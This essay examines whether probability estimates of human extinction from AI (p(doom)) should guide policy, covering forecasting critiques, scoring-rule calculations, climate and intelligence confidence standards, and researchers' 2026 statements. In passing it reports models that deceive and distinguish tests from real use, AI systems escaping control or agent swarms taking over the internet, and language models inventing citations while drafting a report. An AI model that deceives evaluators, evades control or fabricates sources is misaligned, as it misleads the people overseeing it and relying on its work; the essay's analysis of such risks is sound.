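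The remaining basis for these probabilities is judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor say that calling a probability "subjective" merely excuses the forecaster from explaining it. They read the reasons participants gave in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest, and found mostly the kind of speculation anyone might offer about superintelligent machines. Carlsmith is a partial exception because he explained each of his steps, but the objection still applies to the two 40% figures that matter most.

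Molly Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that governments already face serious risks that lack a good reference class, such as the use of nuclear weapons. She quotes the nuclear-policy scholar James Acton, who compares forecasting nuclear use to predicting a modern American election from the results of elections before 1804. Acton still thinks forecasting nuclear use is worth trying, partly because it makes people ask what would raise or lower the danger.

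Her best evidence comes from forecasts of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. On 15 December 2021, the Metaculus community put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34%. That rose to 45% by late January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. In the same weeks, *Foreign Policy* ran an article arguing that Moscow probably wouldn't move on Ukraine, and Al Jazeera ran one headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The case shows that judgement can produce useful numbers about an event with no close precedent. But it is one success picked out afterwards, and the forecasters could draw on satellite images, troop movements and Russia's earlier wars, while nobody has comparable evidence about superintelligence.

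Hickman also gives an example of how people can use numbers to show changes of mind. One person puts extinction from AI at one in a million and another at 10%. Hackers then use AI to shut down the American power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. The second, who had given it an 80% chance, raises theirs only to 10.2%.

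The first person's numbers are inconsistent. If there was a 1% chance of an attack that would raise her estimate to one in a thousand, that possibility alone contributed one in 100,000 to the risk, which is ten times her original total. The mistake supports Hickman's case, since nobody could have caught it if she had said "extremely unlikely" before the attack and "very unlikely" after it.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor accept

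Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander's defence of giving probabilities for one-off events, and say they object only to a particular use of a particular set of forecasts. They don't mind academics forecasting extinction, they think the results may help companies and other private decision-makers, and they don't ask forecasters to stop publishing. In the 2026 introduction they add that they aren't accusing anyone of trying to mislead, and that Narayanan advises a panel of experts who regularly forecast AI's progress and effects.

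They do want forecasters to explain their methods and evidence, so that policymakers can judge whether the justification is good enough. They think policymakers should ignore surveys that only collect researchers' numbers and report the average, because these surveys don't include that explanation.

Narayanan and Kapoor think milestone forecasts are more useful, but they warn against vague or undemanding definitions. When they wrote, more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with the forecast but thought it mattered little to policy, because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, and they considered exam results a poor guide to real work.

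They do not dismiss the risk of catastrophe, either. In their 2026 follow-up essay, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, they say that governments invest far too little in protection against pandemics and large cyberattacks, and that AI makes these dangers worse. They even think the possibility of swarms of AI agents taking over the internet deserves study. They regard warnings of extinction as sincere but wrong, and think these warnings distract from better-grounded dangers.

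### Forecaster F and forecaster G

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record could show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. A good record might otherwise be a reason to trust a forecaster who can't explain her estimate. Suppose forecaster A puts the probability of extinction from AI at 1% and forecaster B puts it at one in a million. A could have the better record because she is slightly more accurate about elections and inflation, even if she overstates every rare danger by a factor of ten thousand.

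Narayanan and Kapoor support this with a thought experiment about two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. F always states it. G does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so she says 1% for an event whose real chance is one in a thousand. The true probabilities of the events are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F is the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that for her to have a 95% chance of getting a better score than G, each must make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score.

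These figures depend on the assumption that F and G forecast different sets of events. If they answer the same questions, the task becomes much easier.

The calculation needs two quantities. One is F's average advantage per forecast, d. The other is the variance V of the difference between the two forecasters' scores on a single forecast, which measures how much luck affects the comparison. F has about a 95% chance of being ahead after N forecasts if

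N ≈ 2.7 × V / d²

(The 2.7 is the square of 1.645, the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in one tail of a bell curve.)

F gains an advantage only on events whose true probability p is below G's floor, which is 0.01. On each of these, F's expected advantage under the logarithmic score is

p × ln(p / 0.01) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / 0.99)

This averages about 0.0025 over values of p from 0 to 0.01. Only one event in a hundred is that unlikely, so F's average advantage over all events is a hundred times smaller, at 0.000025.

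| How F and G are compared (logarithmic score) | F's average advantage, d | Variance of the difference, V | Forecasts needed from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different events, all probabilities | 0.000025 | 0.5 | about 2 billion |
| Same events, all probabilities | 0.000025 | 0.000025 | about 110,000 |
| Same events, only those with a true probability under 1% | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | about 1,100 |

The figure in the first row is higher than Narayanan and Kapoor's hundred million because they estimated only the order of magnitude and left out constant factors. The three answers under the Brier score are about 2 trillion, 80,000 and 800, so the logarithmic score's large advantage in the first row disappears once both forecasters answer the same questions.

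Luck on ordinary events explains the difference between the first two rows. If F gives an event a 70% probability, her logarithmic score is −0.36 if it happens and −1.20 if it doesn't. That gap is more than 30,000 times her average advantage over G. When G forecasts different events, F's luck affects the comparison, but when both give the same event 70%, they get the same score and the luck cancels.

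The last row leaves out the 99% of questions on which F and G always agree. The two forecasters differ only when F goes below 1%, so a scorer can pick out those questions without knowing the true probabilities.

Out of a thousand such events, about five will happen. F gains a little on each event that doesn't happen, about 5 points in all. She loses about half a point on each of the five that do, or 2.5 points. That leaves her 2.5 points ahead, and luck typically moves the result by about 1.6 points either way.

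G's fault is also fairly mild. The events to which she assigns 1% have an average true probability of 0.5%, so she overstates their probability by a factor of two. Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. Suppose a forecaster assigns 1% to each of 300 unrelated events that in fact have a one-in-a-million chance. On those forecasts, three of the events should be expected to happen, but almost certainly none will. If the 1% were right, there would be only about a 5% chance that none happened. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call the systematic overestimation of tail risks undetectable.

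Forecasting a few hundred or a thousand rare events is still a lot for a human, but AI systems might manage it. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that they now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions, and they could answer thousands of the same questions cheaply. He adds that researchers do not yet know how much this performance declines on less traditional questions.

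The same doubt applies to human forecasters, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument still holds for them. They imagine someone with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe her, because skill at forecasting elections has no clear connection with aliens. A good record on a thousand rare events, such as coups, dam failures or bank collapses, would be more relevant, since it would show that she can tell a 1% risk from a much smaller one in those areas. But she could have a perfect record on those events and still exaggerate the danger of AI.

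### Whether the estimates are too high

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most published estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues reinforce the belief. Among those who work on AI safety, a high p(doom) can signal commitment to the cause. The forecasting community overlaps heavily with effective altruism, a movement that takes existential risk seriously, so worried people may be more likely to take up forecasting. A few elections would expose a bias shared by election forecasters, but forecasts of extinction can't be corrected this way.

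Selection could also make estimates too low. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone may refuse to help build it, and employees with shares in an AI company have a financial incentive to believe that its products are safe. Narayanan and Kapoor say they find the reasons for expecting underestimates less persuasive, but their essay omits those reasons.

They also argue that scoring rules encourage high estimates. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong receives an infinite penalty, so they think a forecaster with a wide range of estimates in mind will choose a figure near the top. In a footnote to the essay, they make the more careful claim that the rule rewards her for reporting the mean of her range, though the median may be closer to what people think of as her belief.

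Suppose an expert thinks 0.01%, 0.1% and 10% are equally likely to be the right figure. Her median is 0.1% and her mean is about 3.4%. The mean is the fair betting price, as in Bates's simulation, so reporting it isn't exaggeration, even though it looks high. If she said 10% to be safe, she would expect a worse score than if she reported the mean.

titotal describes a more convincing reason for overestimates, which he calls humility bias. He imagines asking a friend for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a major eruption within 50 years. The friend knows little about volcanoes, thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure of anything, and says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his modesty has made him wrong by a factor of 700. Anyone who treats 1% or 5% as the lowest respectable answer will overstate most rare dangers.

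The wording of a question can matter even more. titotal cites a survey in which college graduates, asked for a percentage, gave a median chance of 5% that humanity would go extinct by 2100. When the researchers gave people examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million. The two answers differ by a factor of 750,000, so at least one must be wrong by a factor of more than 800, whatever the true risk is. The survey doesn't show which format gives answers closer to the truth. The respondents were members of the public, and experts may be harder to sway.

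titotal also lists errors that would make estimates too low, such as assuming that the future will resemble the present or avoiding information that is frightening. Breaking a forecast into steps can have the same effect, as Yudkowsky warned. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, on the assumption that he had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. Trump won. titotal thinks Silver's likeliest mistake was to ignore the correlation between the stages.

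All this gives good reason to expect large errors, but it is weaker evidence that the estimates are mostly too high. The sizes of these biases are unknown, so a policymaker can't correct for them by, say, dividing every estimate by ten.

### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor say they can ignore possible underestimates because the burden of proof falls on people who use high estimates to argue for policies that would restrict freedom. Those people must defend their estimates, including against the charge that they are inflated. Narayanan and Kapoor would ask the same of anyone who proposed restrictions based on low estimates. Their argument rests on a principle of liberal democracy that the state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

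Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to act. They favour policies that make sense across a range of possible risks and do more good than harm even if the risk of extinction is negligible. *AI as Normal Technology*, their long essay on how they expect AI to develop, recommends reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient. In it, they argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies such as electricity.

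A reader who commented on the 2024 essay found this test one-sided and asked why policies shouldn't also have to be helpful if the risk is high. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or, as Narayanan and Kapoor also claim, that they would increase the danger.

This objection is serious because Narayanan and Kapoor's test would also rule out ordinary insurance. A homeowner who can't tell whether her risk of fire is 1% a year or practically zero would never buy it, since it isn't worth its price if the risk is practically zero. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that insurance costs only money, whereas drastic restrictions on AI might also do lasting harm, but they would then need to estimate how likely and how large that harm is. Hickman similarly asks how much restrictions would increase the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor say they would,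 and what range of estimates their recommended policies are meant to suit.

The burden of proof also depends on what one treats as normal. *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the unstated view that things will go well by default and that nothing needs to change until there is overwhelming evidence of danger. Someone could instead treat building superintelligence as the drastic step and ask the companies to justify it. The liberal principle doesn't clearly favour the companies, because a company that risks everyone's lives is also acting on the controversial belief that the risk is acceptable.

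A strict rule requiring companies to prove that a new technology will never cause a catastrophe would have blocked many useful inventions, because nobody can prove that. Where the burden of proof lies determines what happens when the evidence is poor, and people choose where to put it partly by how much they fear allowing a catastrophe and how much they fear blocking a useful technology.

Low estimates can mislead policymakers too. A commenter on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* pointed out that some optimistic forecasters surely expect governments to ban or curb the technology. If a forecaster says 1% because she expects strict regulation, an official who cites that figure as a reason not to regulate is removing the reason it was low. A single p(doom) also doesn't show how much a proposed measure would change the risk, which a commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay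 concluded policymakers need to know.

For some decisions the exact number hardly matters. Another of Hanania's commenters thought that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for much the same response, reducing the risk by a few orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that even 1% would justify drastic action if it were well founded, since billions of lives would be at stake. That is why they object so strongly to a 1% figure that is only a guess. They worry about repeating Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of an infinite reward should decide how one lives. If the loss is large enough, almost any probability above zero would justify almost any policy, so the estimate would no longer affect the decision.

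Better evidence might not persuade governments to act either, as an example in Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up essay suggests. A 2019 report convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank gave a well-grounded warning of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and put the cost of adequate preparation in most countries at $1 to $2 per person per year. Most governments still failed to prepare before Covid-19.

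### Who benefits, and what the forecast is for

The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, who published a book on the history of prediction in 2026, is more concerned with power than with statistics. In *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* (2026), she tells readers to ask whether anyone who announces a high chance of doom stands to gain money or fame, whether an unusual social circle has narrowed that person's view, and what data the figure comes from.

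These are sensible questions about a source, but the answers can't show that a forecast is false. A researcher who profits from a warning may still be right, and a company may profit just as much from reassurance. Véliz also says, in a passage from her book that The Irish Times quoted in September 2026, that estimates are "all over the place because we are clueless". But in the same passage she says the low estimates of superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, so even she doesn't treat all the estimates as equally uninformative.

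Véliz goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor, arguing that the forecasts can add to the danger. She told the newspaper that frightened people may become paralysed, or give more power to those who promise safety but don't deserve that power. This could happen, and an AI company that warns of extinction while offering to prevent it would obviously benefit. But fear can also lead people to demand limits on the same companies, and Véliz doesn't measure which effect is larger. She also observes that the people who bear most of the risk don't make the decisions, which supports asking the companies to justify themselves.

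In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Tim Harford (2026) asks what the forecasts are supposed to achieve. He notes that people make predictions for many reasons, including small talk, attention and reputation. Some do want to help others decide, but he thinks even an accurate number may not be enough for that.

His example comes from Kees van der Heijden, a writer on business strategy, who met planners at a large maker of mainframe computers. They had carefully forecast world demand for computing power, perhaps with perfect accuracy, but had given little thought to whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government that somehow knew the risk from AI was exactly 10% still wouldn't know whether to guard against engineered diseases, attacks on computer networks or systems that escape human control.

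The objection works best against a single p(doom) figure given without the steps behind it. Carlsmith's six steps describe a route to catastrophe, so a reader can see where a government might intervene. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal article by two sceptics of technological doom, similarly calls for careful study of the pathways to disaster and of the assumptions behind precise-looking figures.

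Harford is more hopeful than Véliz about some forecasts of AI risk. He describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems forecast harms of increasing size, from a thousand deaths to the death of a tenth of the world's population. The systems put the chance that AI will kill about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Harford thinks the smaller harms, which people will be able to observe, might be informative about the larger ones. This would partly answer the complaint that AI has no reference class, though titotal's terrorism example shows how unreliable it can be to extrapolate from small disasters to extinction.

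Harford also values the process of forecasting, not only its result. He compares a machine's forecast to a chatbot's essay, which may read well but lets its user avoid the effort of thinking. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), he cites research by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments made people less politically polarised. Harford thinks scenario planning is useful partly because it brings experts and decision-makers together to think about the unexpected. A minister who only receives a percentage gets none of these benefits.

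## The case for reporting likelihood and strength of evidence separately

A minister who hears that the risk from AI is 10% can't tell from the figure alone whether it comes from decades of data or one person's hunch. Scott Alexander replies that she can ask where it came from. Climate scientists and intelligence officers have written rules for reporting how likely an event is separately from how well founded that judgement is. Some of these rules don't allow a number when the evidence is poor, a restriction Narayanan and Kapoor might welcome.

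In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser note that an analyst who gives a candidate a 50% chance may have studied the race closely and found it even, or may know nothing about it. A campaign manager deciding whether to pay for more polling would want to know which is true.

### The climate panel's rules

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, needed common rules for describing uncertainty because its authors had done so in different ways. According to the IPCC's *Annex A* (2017), one working group in the fourth assessment mostly reported likelihoods, another described only the evidence and how far it agreed, and a third mixed likelihoods with levels of confidence.

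*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out a single procedure for judging confidence in a finding. Lead authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate the degree of agreement as low, medium or high. They then use both ratings to choose one of five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". No formula fixes the level, but it should rise as evidence and agreement improve. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report those ratings and give no level of confidence.

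Confidence in this sense is not a probability, so "high confidence" doesn't mean an 80% chance. Authors add a probability only if they know enough to estimate one, as the table shows.

| What the authors can establish | What they report |
|---|---|
| Very little, because the processes are poorly understood or hard to measure | Evidence and agreement only |
| The direction of a change, but not its size | Confidence, where possible |
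| The size to within an order of magnitude | Confidence, where possible, with the assumptions behind the estimate |
| A range | A likelihood for the range if possible, otherwise confidence |
| The probability of an event | A likelihood, which should deserve high or very high confidence |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution and its tails, again with high or very high confidence |

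An IPCC author who gives the probability of an event without mentioning confidence implies that her confidence is high. People who quote a p(doom) follow no such convention. Mastrandrea and colleagues also tell authors not to use "about as likely as not", their term for 33% to 66%, to express ignorance. Alexander, by contrast, says that someone who knows nothing should answer 50%.

Authors must also publish a "traceable account" of how they weighed the evidence, similar to the explanation Narayanan and Kapoor want from forecasters. The guidance also warns authors that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that experts tend to underestimate the chance that their whole understanding of a system is wrong.

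A panel that applied these rules to human extinction from AI would probably report "limited evidence, low agreement" and give no probability. That would be honest, but an official couldn't tell whether the panel's members had 0.01% or 10% in mind. Mastrandrea and colleagues do encourage authors to say what they can about unlikely outcomes with severe consequences, and to judge causes and effects separately. A panel might have little idea whether AI systems will ever take power from humanity, but be quite sure that it would be a catastrophe if they did. Carlsmith, for example, gave 40% to some of the earlier steps in his estimate and 95% to the last.

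### The American intelligence standard

American intelligence analysts also separate likelihood from confidence, under the directive *Analytic Standards* (2015) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Their likelihood terms resemble the IPCC's, but the probability ranges differ.

| IPCC term | Probability | US intelligence term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
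| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

For the dispute over extinction, the IPCC scale is as coarse as Kent's table even when readers understand its terms correctly, because "very unlikely" covers both 1% and 10%. The American scale separates those two figures but has no term for anything below 1%.

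Analysts must also explain how much confidence they have in the basis for a judgement, given their sources, their reasoning and their understanding of the subject. They must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. "We have low confidence that an attack is likely" could easily sound like a prediction that no attack will come. An analyst should write that an attack is likely, then say in a separate sentence that she has low confidence in this judgement because it rests on one second-hand source.

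The IPCC and American intelligence systems differ most when the evidence is poor. An IPCC author would normally give a probability only if her confidence was high. An American intelligence analyst can state a likelihood and add that her confidence is low. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong. On extinction from AI, the analyst might write "very unlikely" and "low confidence", where the IPCC author would give no likelihood. Officials who have to decide about AI soon may find the American practice more useful, because they will act on some view of the likelihood whether or not experts supply one.

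In practice, however, there have been years of confusion over what confidence levels mean, according to a research note from the National Intelligence University (2024), with information up to April 2019. The flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes included confidence levels without explaining them. An earlier version of the directive then required agencies to state their confidence but didn't define it, so each agency chose its own criteria. Analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. The disagreements continued after the 2015 rule about separate sentences.

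Part of the trouble is that the same facts bear on both judgements. The NIU note gives, as an example of nonsense, a low-confidence forecast that Sylvania will almost certainly invade Freedonia tomorrow. This sounds absurd because invasions are rare and nobody could be nearly certain of one without strong evidence.

A person can be nearly certain of something on general grounds alone. In 2007, CIA director Michael Hayden briefed President George W. Bush about a nuclear reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar. Hayden thought it was obviously part of a weapons programme, but his analysts could find no other part of the programme, so he gave the judgement with low confidence. Bush said his policy allowed a pre-emptive attack only on an imminent threat, and decided not to strike.

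Friedman and Zeckhauser describe a doctor who tells a patient that she almost certainly doesn't have a particular disease. The doctor may have run many tests, or may only know that the disease is rare. Similarly, one person may be 99% sure that AI won't kill everyone because she has studied how people could control it, while another may be equally sure because no earlier technology has killed everyone.

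### What "confidence" can mean

Friedman and Zeckhauser think the word "confidence" causes trouble because it covers at least three separate things. One is the reliability of the available evidence, meaning how far a judgement rests on facts about the case rather than on the analyst's prior beliefs. In principle, one could measure this by comparing her present view with the view she would hold if she had started with no opinion.

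An expert can also report the range of reasonable opinion, meaning how widely the estimates she considers defensible vary. When President Obama asked for the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan, the head of the CIA's bin Laden team said 95% and the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, said 60%. Obama asked why they differed, and Morell explained that the counterterrorism officials trusted their methods after several recent successes, while his own work on Iraq's weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. Reporting only the average of the two estimates, 77.5%, would have left out the reasons for the disagreement.

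The remaining sense is responsiveness to new information, which is how much the analyst expects her estimate to change if she keeps working, given the time and money available.

An estimate can be unlikely to change with further research even when the range of reasonable opinion is wide. Suppose an expert puts the risk of some disaster at 10% because she thinks 1% and 19% are equally likely to be the right figure. If a year of research could settle which is right, she should expect her estimate to move nine points, up or down. If no feasible research could settle it, her estimate will stay at 10%, though the range of reasonable opinion is just as wide.

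In standard decision theory, someone who has to choose today should treat that 10% the same as a 10% based on excellent data. Confidence matters more when she can wait, or when she has to justify the choice to other people. When Obama ordered the raid in the spring of 2011, American officials had run out of ways to learn who was in the compound, and every week of delay gave bin Laden another chance to leave. At al-Kibar the analysts were surer of their conclusion, but the reactor was years from producing material for a weapon and they could keep watching it.

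Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether decision-makers use these distinctions by giving 223 national security professionals at the National War College three hypothetical decisions, including whether to launch a raid to rescue hostages. Participants read that the chance the hostages were in the compound was either 60% or 75%. The description also varied at random in whether the analysts had much reliable evidence, whether they disagreed, and whether more work might change their assessment.

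Probability, disagreement and responsiveness all affected participants' support for acting, while the effect of reliable evidence narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Responsiveness had its largest effect on ratings of whether decision-makers should gather more information before choosing, and this was twice as large as its next largest effect. Participants evidently understood the extra information and used it sensibly, but an experiment with invented cases can't show that such information leads to better decisions.

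### A milestone forecast and an extinction forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that by the end of 2027 an AI system will succeed half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person a month, or about 160 working hours. The research organisation METR measures how long a task AI systems can complete at that success rate. In May 2026, its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

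Going from 16 hours to 160 takes about 3.3 doublings. Sarma and colleagues cite a trend in which the length doubled roughly every seven months from 2019. At that rate, the milestone would come in early 2028, about 23 months after METR evaluated the model in March 2026, and the forecast would narrowly fail. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), found a doubling time of about four months for a stricter version of the measure, which would put the milestone in spring 2027.

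This forecast therefore rests on a good deal of evidence about the case, though METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything beyond 16 hours. Reasonable people disagree widely about the estimate, but much of their disagreement is about which trend will continue. New information could change the estimate a lot within months, because developers keep releasing models that METR or others can test. An official whose decision depends on this milestone has a good reason to wait a little, if the delay would do little harm.

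Evan Hubinger's forecast of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade must depend heavily on general beliefs about how very capable AI would behave, since nobody has observed such a system. Informed people also disagree widely, giving figures from under 1% to far above 10%.

It is harder to say how much new information could change an extinction forecast. Friedman and Zeckhauser observe that any estimate of the chance of war between the United States and China by 2030 would be highly speculative, but that further study probably wouldn't change it much in time to matter, so in that sense it is as well founded as it will ever be. If extinction forecasts are similar, there is no point in waiting for a better number. Experiments on whether people can control capable AI systems might change these forecasts much more than general study would, but only if people agreed beforehand on what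 the results would mean.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 experts, describes the evidence on loss of control in words. It reports progress in AI abilities that could undermine human control, and growing experimental evidence of deception, including models that can tell a test from real use. But it says there is "insufficient evidence to reliably determine" whether and how today's abilities and tendencies would develop into a loss of control, and that it is hard to say at what point the danger would justify compulsory safeguards. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) quotes the report's description of AI's overall trajectory as "deeply uncertain", and a summary by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *International AI safety report 2026* (2026), includes a slowdown or plateau among the possibilities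 before 2030.

"Insufficient evidence" describes how much the experts know about loss of control, but not how likely they think it is. One minister could take the phrase to mean there is no reason to worry, and another could take it to mean nobody can rule out disaster. The American standard for intelligence analysis would require an analyst to tell them which reading was closer to her view.

The international report lists the lack of detailed threat models and uncertainty estimates among the gaps in the evidence. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in research on catastrophic risk, where writers usually convey uncertainty through narrative or several scenarios and seldom through explicit probabilities. The European Union's code of practice asks AI developers to use "state of the art" risk assessment methods, but there is no agreement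 on what those are. Jackson and colleagues describe one framework that sorts risks into broad bands and has assessors record their assumptions and uncertainties, which is fairly close to the climate panel's practice.

### Ranges in place of single numbers

Some philosophers and statisticians would express the uncertainty in the probability itself, using imprecise probabilities. An expert gives a range, such as 0.4% to 3%, because she thinks the evidence doesn't favour any single figure within it. She also declines to say how likely each figure is to be right. If she did, she could use those likelihoods to average the figures into a single probability.

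Ramsey's betting test still works for an expert who gives a range of probabilities, but she has no single fair price. If a ticket pays $100 when the event happens, an expert whose range is 0.4% to 3% will buy it for less than 40 cents, sell it for more than $3, and do neither at prices in between.

If the same $1 billion safety measure would certainly prevent a $100 billion catastrophe, it is worth buying when the chance of that catastrophe is above 1%.

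| Expert's range | Expected loss the measure prevents | Is it worth $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% to 3% | $0.4 billion to $3 billion | Undecided |
| 2% to 12% | $2 billion to $12 billion | Yes, anywhere in the range |

The range of 2% to 12% is almost four times as wide in percentage points, but it settles the question because all of it lies above 1%. An official who receives it only needs the experts to agree that the number isn't below 1%, even if they disagree about its exact value.

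One objection is that a range from 0.4% to 3% only postpones the official's choice. She must either buy the measure or not, and if she does nothing while the experts deliberate, she is acting as if the chance were below 1%. A range can also protect the expert who gives it, since someone who says "between 0 and 50%" will seldom look foolish. And an expert may find it no easier to defend 0.4% as a lower limit than 1.5% as a single estimate.

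Defenders of ranges can reply that postponing a choice is sometimes correct, and that a range helps to show when. Suppose the official treats 0.4% and 3% as equally likely. The average is 1.7%, so buying the measure now has an expected net benefit of $0.7 billion. If a study could tell her at once which figure was right, she would buy only if it was 3%, and her expected net benefit would rise to $1 billion. The study is therefore worth up to $0.3 billion. If the danger were spread evenly over ten years and the study took the first of them, it would be worth only half that, because nobody would be protected that year. With a range of 2% to 12%, the same study would be worth nothing for this decision, since she would buy the measure whatever the result.

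This calculation works only because the official gave weights to the two figures, which a strict believer in imprecise probabilities refuses to do. Without weights, she needs another rule. She could act on the top of the range because she most fears a catastrophe, or on the bottom because she thinks the burden of proof lies with people who want restrictions. She can't use evidence to choose between these rules. A range at least makes it obvious that she has to choose, whereas a single estimate of 1.5% would seem to settle the matter. But the objection is right that when an urgent decision depends on where in the range the probability lies, she can't make it from the range alone.

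### Scenarios and triggers

In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments spend less time on probabilities. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because such a war is plausible, would matter greatly and takes a long time to prepare for. Sarma and colleagues suggest treating AGI forecasts the same way, as scenarios for which each agency can plan its response. Some measures, such as hiring people who can evaluate AI systems, are useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Others, such as strict near-term safety requirements, make sense only if it arrives soon.

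Planners can't avoid probabilities completely this way. They can consider only a few scenarios, and calling one "plausible" involves a rough judgement of how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues also concede that planners could justify almost any precaution by pointing to a sufficiently terrible scenario.

They want governments to decide in advance what evidence would make them change their plans. Anyone planning for a distant AGI should reconsider if AI systems complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if AI automates more than half of AI research. The right signal depends on the policy. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat as soon as it exists, so governments should base security measures on demonstrated abilities. Governments can base help for displaced workers on job losses and wages, provided that they have set up the programmes beforehand.

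These triggers are meant to start a reassessment, and Sarma and colleagues warn against using them to set off a fixed response. AI systems have passed professional exams and topped benchmarks meant to last for years, but no single achievement changed policy dramatically. People find it hard to specify a threshold in advance, and then disagree about what it means when a system crosses it. But these disagreements could also let officials reassess repeatedly without deciding anything, which is the same complaint made about ranges. A trigger would be harder to ignore if a government also named the decision it would reopen and the person responsible for that decision.

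How far the report itself can be trusted depends partly on its evidence. Three language models, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, drafted most of it between October and December 2025. The human researchers checked every reference and found invented citations, outdated facts and passages that overstated how confident the sources were. They say any remaining errors don't affect their conclusions, and they noticed no consistent slant in the mistakes.

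Sarma and colleagues also recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and the three models came from companies of that kind. Readers can judge the advice about scenarios and triggers by its reasoning, but they have to take more on trust when the report rates one signal about AGI's arrival "High" and another "Low".

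## Whether individual experts should voice their views on AI risk

The IPCC and the American intelligence agencies give their experts rules for describing risk, but an AI researcher has no such rules for posting her own p(doom) online and must decide for herself whether to do so. In September 2026, several researchers at AI companies voiced their views on AI risk, and other technologists called them irresponsible. The researchers' claims were narrower than many of the replies suggest, so their exact wording matters.

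### The statements of September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. In posts reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. He also wrote, without giving a probability, that the people developing it sincerely think AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

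Evan Hubinger replied within an hour and a half, agreeing with Coxon that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Financial Express notes that this figure is his own, not Anthropic's. The estimate covers several more years than Coxon's warning, so someone could accept it and still think extinction by 2030 very unlikely.

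In the same post, Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) for superintelligence. He later added that current models pose a low risk. According to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he is worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one. His 10% estimate therefore mostly reflects the risk from future systems.

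On 9 September the BBC presenter Victoria Derbyshire asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, whether he thought the chance was greater than 10%. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that he replied, "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me", and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. He also said it would be "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1%.

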